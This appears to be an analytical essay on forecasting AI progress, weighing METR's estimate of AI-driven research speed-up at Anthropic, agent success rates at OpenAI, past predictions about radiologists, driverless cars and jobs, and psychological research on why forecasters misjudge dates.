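METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range for the speedup was 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*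 (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that figure very uncertain.

Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. (If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74.) In their model's forecasts, published less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version was the most aggressive, and it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. Progress was now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure, by their estimate.

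All the authors then came to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

To get the new dates, they extended several simple trends, including Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI carries out. The results ran from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. They also used their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This filtering deserves less trust than the trends, because it keeps only futures to which the model had given a very low probability, and those depend on extreme values of inputs that nobody has measured. When they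 also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later again.

METR's estimate is less solid than the reaction to it suggested. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

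The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But it saw no evidence of obstacles that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though its view of them changed several times during the investigation.

Staff gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

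OpenAI's figures show a milder change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024. That is a speed-up of 17%. Part of the difference could come from the comparison period, because it already includes the fast progress of reasoning models. Anthropic was also catching up with its competitors for part of the period, and a company that is catching up can improve faster than the field as a whole.

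At the low end of METR's range, 1.3, the same 80% share implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's range therefore includes both a result many informed people expected and one that would have astonished them.

### Short tasks in real research work

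In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam rejects forecasts based on benchmarks. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how well their agents do tasks from their own staff. He calculates that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from capability scores put this 80% horizon 33 times as high as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as high as Google's. The horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100.

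Part of the gap was predictable. METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time for the same task. Benchmark tasks also come with clear instructions and an automatic check, while a researcher's request may be vague or impossible. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and still got only 16 minutes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report behind part of his argument, gives success rates for agents working without help:

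| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages cover kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35% of those involving launching one, and 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

The size of Naam's gap depends on the success rate. At a success rate near 50%, OpenAI's agents handle tasks of two to four hours, while an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 17 hours on METR's tasks in April. The gap between these figures is a factor of four to nine, much smaller than 33, although newer models would probably widen it.

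Even the 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only 20 months (five doublings at four months each) if real-world performance grew as fast as the benchmark trend. Naam's more important claim is therefore that it grows much more slowly, which he bases on OpenAI's figures for 80% success between June and October. The table suggests faster growth at lower success rates. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could manage at a fixed, modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Agents seem to be improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones.

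OpenAI's data also have weaknesses. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays the report's caveat that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rates overstate progress if researchers learned to give agents suitable work, and understate it if they gave agents harder work as the models improved. OpenAI's September post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and that the company left out uncertain cases. In that earlier data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

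Naam's figures and METR's report can both be right, because AI doesn't have to finish a task alone to speed up research. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of their gains came from AI assistance rather than from AI working on its own. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher hours if its failures are quick to spot.

The low success rates are a better argument against the 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher. To reach that milestone, AI would have to work without human researchers, even on the kinds of work where it now succeeds a quarter of the time. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that system would still work under human supervision.

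### Frequent revision

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates substantially in both directions in less than two years. It moved them later in May and December 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. Forecasters who take in evidence promptly should move in both directions, though critics could take the changes as a sign that the method produces whatever the forecasters currently feel. By contrast, the all-tasks date in the AI Impacts surveys has only moved earlier.

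Most of the group's changes to its median forecast were also small compared with its stated uncertainty, though readers who remembered only the median saw a forecast that kept changing. Lifland's first time-horizon model had an 80% range of 2025 to 2039, and the revised median of 2029 was well inside it. In August 2026, his 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

New measurements of AI explain part of the spring revision and most of the November one. But the earlier nine-month shift came from a programming error, and the two-year shift in May 2025 came from changes to the model only weeks after publication. Replacing a three-year target with a one-year target reduces the required growth by 1.6 doublings, or about six months, and Kokotajlo made this change because a single model impressed him. Such changes add no information about how fast AI is improving, but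 they can move the forecast date as much as a year of data.

The speed-up that was so unlikely under the group's model is the strongest sign of a fault in the model. One such miss proves little, but it should reduce confidence in the model. Suppose the group had initially given a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and had put the chance of a speed-up this large at 30% if it was badly wrong and 4% if it was sound. After seeing the speed-up, the group should raise the chance that the model is badly wrong to about 45%. The real figure should be lower, because this calculation treats METR's central estimate as certain. The group looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

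The group was right to move its dates earlier if AI speeds up research more than the model allowed. But if Anthropic had a burst of progress from causes that won't repeat, extending it through 2027 will give dates that are too early. By the random-walk formula, estimating the yearly trend from a single year of data makes the variance of a two-year forecast three times as large as it would be if the trend were known.

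The November forecast will be harder to check than a forecast of solar module prices. Its milestone depends on whether a company would prefer AIs or people as researchers if it had to choose, and no company is likely to test this. Forecasts of OpenAI's success rates or of METR's next speed-up estimate would be easier to score, and a year of them would show whether the model has improved.

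## Predictions about jobs, driverless cars and other social change

A forecast of AI's social effects has to estimate correctly both when AI will gain an ability and how long people will then take to use it widely enough to matter. Famous predictions about radiologists and driverless cars failed largely because the forecasters expected too short a delay between the ability and its widespread use.

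That delay can be longer because a system has to be reliable in rare cases as well as common ones, regulators have to allow it, someone has to accept liability for its mistakes, employers have to reorganise work around it, and it has to be cheap enough. Suppose a forecaster gives each of these five conditions an 80% chance of being met by a certain date. If they are independent, the chance that all five are met is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The true figure is probably higher, because the conditions usually aren't independent (a reliable system is also easier to approve and insure), but it cannot exceed 80%.

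### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. According to a longer quotation in Inside Story, an Australian magazine, Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that "it might be ten years". Both deadlines, 2021 and 2026, have passed.

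Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the United States has about 10% more radiologists than it had ten years ago. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, a fifth of them for more than 60 days, and average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, which develops its own AI tools, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. (The shortage of 600 people in the headline of Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, concerns imaging technologists, who are not radiologists, so it doesn't test Hinton's claim.)

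The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about a task from his advice about a career. The prediction was partly right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* reports that by early 2026 American regulators had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, around three quarters of them for radiology. But most radiology models detect only one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals.

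Hinton later conceded some of this in an email to the New York Times, whose story also ran in The Star as *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). He said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Software for reading mammograms had already done well in trials and then disappointed in practice. In trials in the 1990s, doctors who used computer-aided detection read mammograms more accurately than doctors who worked alone. American regulators approved the software in 1998, and by 2010 doctors used it for about 74% of mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software carried out 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. One likely reason is that doctors trusted the software too much. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw its prompts identified barely half of the cancers,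 compared with 68% for those who didn't.

Regulation and liability are the main obstacles to replacing radiologists altogether. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and disputes the claim.

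The rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because they already let radiologists use AI as an assistant, and only about half do. In a 2025 survey, just 19% of respondents who had started trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. Poor reliability outside test conditions seems to be limiting even this use.

Another common explanation is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, but this probably protects fewer jobs than the requirement that a human read the images. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that reading took up 36% of radiologists' time. If AI did all the reading, each scan would take 64% as much of a radiologist's time, and the number of scans would have to rise by 56% to keep everyone busy. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so radiologists would still have about a fifth less work.

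Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was riskier than his prediction. A radiology residency often lasts five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have run out by about 2022, while demand was rising. Gans and his co-authors did better in their later book *Prediction Machines*, which examined what radiologists do and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including interpreting the machine's output and sometimes overriding it.

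In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity compares medical AI with early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. He thinks medical AI is closer to where those cars were in 2010 than to where they are in 2026.

### Driverless cars

In August 2016 Ford announced that it intended to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in commercial operation in 2021, in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service (Ford 2016). It specified a level 4 vehicle, which needs no human driver under a defined set of conditions. At least one other company had the same target year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*.

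Elon Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla, promised more and sooner. In 2019 he said, "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road." The Drive's *Elon Musk promised 1 million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020* found that none were available.

Ford missed its date too. Tesla started a small service in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. Musk had called regulatory approval the big uncertainty, but the monitor suggests that the software wasn't ready either.

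Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has come closest to what Ford and Musk described. It has about 4,000 cars and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, about 50 million of them in the previous three months. At that rate, Waymo drives roughly 200 million miles a year, or around one in every 15,000 of the approximately three trillion miles Americans drive.

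Rare events explain much of the delay in driverless cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American car insurers' research institute, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas. The human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles, or one every 246,000 miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Musk had promised a hands-free drive across the United States by late 2017. An average human driver could make that trip of about 3,000 miles about 80 times between crashes, so one successful trip would have been almost no evidence that the car was as safe as a person. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less often than those drivers, a company needs about 740,000 miles without a crash.

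Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles in the insurers' study, 68% fewer than human drivers. But in Austin, their crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). A larger analysis by Waymo itself shows 82% fewer crashes with injuries, but it covers only city streets.

Freeways have been harder. Google had aimed for them since it started its driverless car project in 2009, and Waymo first offered driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

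Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its rides on city streets continue.

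California's regulators stopped the freeway rides because of a fault that Waymo had already tried to fix. Reliability in rare cases has therefore held up driverless cars more than regulation has. Cost could become the next obstacle. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars completed a record 1.53 million rides in California in September but carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles. Losing the freeways makes this worse because airport trips are a large part of the potential business, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman points out in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

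### Job losses

The best-known number about AI and jobs comes from Frey and Osborne (2013), who estimated the probability of computerisation for 702 occupations in *The Future of Employment* and concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. Many readers took this to mean that almost half of all jobs would soon disappear. According to a reply in Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work*, the study "wasn't even a prediction". It estimated which jobs technology could take over, not how many jobs employers would automate or how quickly, so it isn't a dated forecast. Readers had some reason to expect a date, since even the critics Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, describe the result as covering the next 10 to 20 years.

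Employment figures can't refute a claim about what technology could do, but they are strong evidence against the popular reading. The United States had 147.7 million jobs in 2013 and 170.0 million in 2024, a rise of 15%, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. New jobs could have hidden losses in particular occupations, but Handel (2022), in *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, found little evidence of dramatic trends in the occupations considered most vulnerable. Coelli and Borland also object to the 47% figure itself, because Frey and Osborne relied on subjective judgement to label occupations as fully automatable.

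Other people gave dates. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor, said several times that robots would probably take about half of all jobs within a decade, according to American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, or by 2030. As with his statement about AGI in 2026, the word "could" makes the warning hard to prove wrong. Amodei has more recently argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

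According to Todd, AI had not had a large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, so it cannot have had a large effect on output per worker either. Most forecasters had expected this, a success that is easy to overlook because nothing happened. Some technology companies, including Snap and Block, have named AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people. Their statements are hard to weigh, since investors may prefer that explanation to falling sales.

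The lack of a clear change in national figures is weak evidence against Amodei's warning. AI assisted with only about 5.7% of work at the end of 2025. Even if it halved the time that work took, total working time would fall by less than 3%, and the normal variation in national statistics could hide a change that small. Entry-level office workers are also a small part of the workforce, so companies could hire far fewer of them without much change in total employment. A better test would compare young office workers with their older colleagues and with young people in other jobs.

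Reorganising office work is probably the slowest step in automating it. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people in the 1990s expected spreadsheets to eliminate the need for accountants. Instead, spreadsheets took over the routine calculations, and accountants moved into more complex advisory work.

Content moderation, by contrast, is now largely automated. Mousa reports that machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Moderation was probably easier to automate because the company controls the whole process, most individual mistakes do little harm, and nobody needs a licence to moderate posts.

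### Social scientists in the pandemic

Social trends are hard to forecast even without a new technology. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments held during the first year of COVID-19. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists forecast American trends for each of the next 12 months. They could choose from 12 measures covering life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, support for the two main parties, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. Every team received the same 39 months of past data. In November, 120 teams, some of them new, forecast the remaining six months with more recent data.

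The organisers compared the May forecasts with those of 802 members of the public, and compared both rounds of forecasts with three simple statistical rules. One rule used the average of past values, another used a random walk, and the third extended a straight line through past data.

| Comparison | May 2020 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists beat the public | 4 of 12 measures | not tested |
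| Scientists beat all three rules | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Scientists beat the average of the rules | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Beating all three rules is a demanding test, because nobody knew in advance which would do best on each measure. But the scientists often failed the easier test too. On political polarisation, their November errors were about twice as large as the straight line's.

The pandemic also reversed the usual pattern of errors growing with the forecast horizon. The May forecasts had an average error of 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the last six, on a scale where 1 is the typical error of a one-month no-change forecast in the historical data. Many trends moved sharply when the pandemic began and later started to return to their old levels, while the forecasts stayed close to the last pre-pandemic values. Forecasters who ignore a temporary shock can therefore make larger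 errors about next month than about next year.

In May, teams that entered both tournaments forecast November to April with an average error of 2.54. When they forecast the same months again in the autumn, their average error was 1.99. Their updated forecasts were no better than those of the new teams, so the improvement seems to have come from the additional data rather than from practice.

About half of the teams used only theory or intuition, and they did worse than those that used past data. Simple models were more accurate than complex ones. Teams did somewhat better if their members had published on the subject or had entered forecasting tournaments before. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

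These results support using base rates and simple trends to forecast social change, but they don't show that AI's effects are unpredictable. The study covered attitudes and moods in one unusual year, whereas the State of AI Report's one-year predictions about adoption and company behaviour were among its most accurate. Amodei's warning that AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs within five years is harder to check against past data, because no earlier technology has done that.

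### Whether AI will shorten the delay

Herpfer's reassurance about jobs assumes that AI does not become AGI. Accountants could move to other tasks because spreadsheets did only some of their work, but an AI that could do every task would leave no other tasks for them to move to. It could also do much of the work needed to deploy it. In a hospital, it could write the software that connects it to patient records, check its accuracy on local scans, redesign the workflow and draft the application to regulators. The slow decade in radiology would be a poor guide to how fast such an AI would spread, because people had to do all of this for hundreds of narrow tools.

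Some evidence supports this. To cover even a modest part of a day's work with today's tools, a radiologist has to switch between dozens of models, and one general model could replace many of them. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than most forecasters expected. But revenue measures use, and employees can use a chatbot without their employer reorganising anything. This fits Sam Altman's view that the economy's inertia slows adoption.

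More capable AI would do less to speed up other steps. Evidence of safety on real roads accumulates only as fast as cars drive the miles, and even after 271 million miles Waymo cannot yet measure fatal crashes separately. Developers of medical AI need new approval when they retrain a model, so faster progress could widen the gap between the best AI and the versions hospitals are allowed to use.

Liability may be easier to settle, because a company can accept it by contract. Digital Diagnostics sells software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. If a clinic follows the approved conditions of use, the company pays for damage caused by the software's errors.

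Gans is more confident that other jobs will survive because radiologists kept theirs, even though their work seemed especially easy to automate. That inference is weak for occupations without similar legal protection. Software developers need no licence, and their employers can often test and reverse a change within hours, so the delay before automation could be much shorter for them than for radiologists or taxi drivers.

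## Experiments on why people misjudge dates

Forecasters expected driverless cars too early and AI's success in mathematics too late, so neither general optimism nor general pessimism can explain both errors. Psychologists have studied two biases that might explain them. People underestimate how long their own projects will take and how far exponential growth will go. Most of the experiments used students or members of the public rather than AI researchers, and the participants had little to gain from a bold answer.

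### How long projects take

The planning fallacy is the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, even when one knows that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured it among 37 Canadian psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would finish, along with the dates they would expect if everything went as well as possible and if everything went as badly as possible.

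| Prediction | Days predicted | Days taken | Finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Even the average worst-case estimate was a week too short, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer. Students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later (a correlation of 0.77), so a forecaster can be right about the order in which projects will finish even when the dates are wrong.

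In another of their studies, students predicted when they would finish everyday tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Schoolwork took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and other tasks took 9.2 instead of 5.0. The students were on average 74% certain of meeting their dates for schoolwork, but met only 37% of them. The researchers told some students beforehand that they would check the predictions against the results. This made no difference, so the students probably weren't just trying to look efficient.

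Of the students who had a deadline set by someone else, 81% met it, but only 39% finished by the earlier date they had predicted. Ford's 2021 date for driverless cars is more like the students' predictions than their deadlines, because nobody outside the company enforced it.

Buehler and his co-authors asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7% were about past experience, and only 3% were about problems that might come up. Plans leave out events beyond the planner's control. Canada promised British Columbia a railway by 1881 when the province joined in 1871, but an economic depression and political changes delayed completion until 1885.

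When the researchers did nothing to correct the bias, tasks took on average between 1.2 and 1.8 times as long as predicted. That error is too small to explain the worst AI predictions, such as the computer chess champion, which took four times as long as Simon and Newell expected. The students already knew how to write an essay, whereas nobody in 1957 knew how to build a program that could beat the world champion. The planning fallacy may have contributed to Simon and Newell's error, but misjudging the difficulty of the problem probably mattered more.

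### Predicting from similar past projects

The usual remedy is to base the date on how long similar projects took. Buehler and colleagues tested a version of this on 123 students, who had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. One group received no special instructions before predicting when they would finish. Another first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished earlier assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish if they followed that pattern and described how that might happen.

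| Preparation | Days predicted | Days taken | Finished on time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past hardly improved students' predictions. When students linked it to the present task, the bias disappeared, but the typical prediction was as far from the truth as before, because students now predicted dates that were too late about as often as dates that were too early. A similar adjustment to AI forecasts could stop them from being too early on average without making any single forecast more reliable.

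The blog post *Planning Fallacy* goes further and recommends asking how long similar projects took, while ignoring everything special about the present one, or, better still, asking an experienced outsider. The experiments only partly support this advice. The students usually finished assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished this exercise earlier than that, so predicting from their own record would have made them far too pessimistic. Outsiders who were asked to predict when another student would finish relied more on past experience and overestimated how long the student would take.

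AI forecasts since 2025 show a similar split. Company leaders, who were predicting the results of their own projects, gave dates that were slightly too early, and almost everyone else gave dates that were too late. The parallel is only suggestive, because company leaders also know more about unreleased models than outsiders do and have financial reasons to sound optimistic.

The remedy also requires finished projects to compare with. People forecasting deployment have some, such as the mammogram-reading software that regulators approved in 1998. Nobody has built an AGI, so people forecasting one have to choose between loose comparisons, and that choice could determine the date they predict.

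### Steep curves continued too flatly

In experiments on exponential growth, people err in the other direction. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the beginning of a rapidly growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. Ninety per cent gave less than half the correct value. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives an example of such a series, an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the index reaches 22,026.

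A simple formula describes how people continue such a series. If the true growth factor per year is *e*^*b*, people answer as if it were *α* × *e*^(*βb*). Here *β* is the share of the growth rate they take into account, and *α* is a multiplier that does not depend on the growth rate. For most people in the 1975 experiments, *β* was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example, *b* is 1. If *α* is also 1, someone with a *β* of 0.20 multiplies 148 by 1.22 five times and expects about 400 instead of 22,026. Someone working from a graph expects about 180.

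A *β* of 0.20 makes the doubling time seem five times as long as it is. If AI's task time horizon doubles every four months, it grows from one hour to one work-month in about 30 months. Someone with this *β* would expect that to take more than 12 years.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* reports that people do no better when they see more of the series. Experience mainly raised *α*, so experienced people gave larger numbers for every series but were hardly better at telling fast growth from slow. AI forecasters could make the same mistake after a surprise by moving all their dates earlier whether or not the underlying trends had changed.

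Inverting the series so that the numbers fell instead of rising helped much more. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students the equivalent of population growth described by square miles per person. The median student then took account of 54–65% of the rate, and the best quarter answered correctly. The researchers asked other students when a falling series would reach a given level. The correct answer was always 1980, five years after the last value shown, and three quarters of the students were no more than about two years late. AI forecasters could also use a falling measure, such as the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability.

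The wording of the growth rate also affects people's estimates. *Intuition and exponential growth* asked people how many cases of an infectious disease there would be after a period of steady growth, giving some a daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time.

| Growth | How researchers described it | Median guess | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 |
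| Slow | doubles every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| Fast | 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Fast | doubles every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 |

When growth was slow and given as a doubling time, the median guess was slightly too high. When growth was fast, the median guess was too low in both versions, by a factor of about four when growth was given as a doubling time and 67 when it was given as a percentage. METR reports a doubling time, which should therefore help readers, though probably not enough when growth is very fast.

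People make a similar mistake with charts. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth. A logarithmic scale turns an exponential curve into a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic in which people using that scale came close to the right values, while people using an ordinary scale guessed far too low. But *Is my visualization better than yours?* reports that people overestimated growth on the logarithmic scale. A forecaster who reads logarithmic charts may therefore have no bias towards late dates, or may even be biased towards early ones.

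Todd made this kind of error in his forecasts of AI test scores. Someone who counts percentage points would match a rise from 2% to 4% with one from 10% to 12%, whereas on an exponential trend it matches one from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath's rise from 2% to 40% was a little over four doublings. (Counting doublings only works for low scores, since no score can double from 60%.)

Todd gives a second reason for his errors, besides misreading a curve. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. That was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but it made his forecasts too low. He says he had corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved, but because he corrected them together, we can't tell from his case which mattered more.

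### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecaster who isn't sure of a date can give a range, but people tend to make their ranges too narrow. In November 2024 the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini published a quiz, *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). He asked readers for 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030. For many of these, readers had to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

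Carlini could show that the answers were overconfident before any of the questions resolved. His example in *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) is a question about what share of the other participants the best AI would beat in a major programming contest. Respondents could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0–100%, but their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall inside more than half of them. For instance, if three people answer 40–60%, 65–80% and 85–95%, at most one can be right.

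A single question like this isn't conclusive, because well-calibrated people can all miss the same one. Across many questions, their ranges would contain the answer about 90% of the time, but Carlini reports the same overconfidence on every question.

Other people who follow AI did better in the AI 2025 survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their ranges for benchmark scores were close to perfectly calibrated. But giving a range was optional, and the forecasts covered only a year, while Carlini's questions had horizons of more than two years. His result is probably the better guide to how people in general handle uncertainty about AI, though the survey shows that a self-selected group can be well calibrated over a year.

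Participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* also strongly overestimated how accurately they had predicted such growth. A pocket calculator can prevent arithmetic mistakes but not a misunderstanding of how exponential growth works.

Even careful specialists give ranges that are too narrow when they don't suspect a source of error. In 1912 the physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using a faulty value for the viscosity of air. His result was off by only 0.6%, but that was three times the standard deviation he had estimated. An AI timeline model can have the same problem if its range allows for uncertainty in every input but not for a mistake in the model's structure.

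### Tetlock's studies of experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions, according to the WNYC radio interview *The Guessing Game*. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of the resulting book, reports that experts were no more accurate in their own field than outside it, and that expertise increased their confidence more than their accuracy. Their style of thinking made more difference. People who combine many ideas and readily change their minds, whom Tetlock called "foxes", forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

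Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts, though they were occasionally right about remote events such as the civil war in Yugoslavia. They also made many wrong predictions, such as a global depression, according to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock. One famous success is therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast AI, unless their other predictions are also on record.

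Reviewers often exaggerated Tetlock's results. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* that the original study did not find that experts forecast as badly as chimpanzees throwing darts. The original study also had no evidence on whether people can forecast more than five years ahead.

Their paper reports on forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked specialists and generalists how likely it was that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and that national borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts could be scored only in 2022. Tetlock and his co-authors chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, because both change slowly and have known causes. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.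 Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the short-range forecasts.

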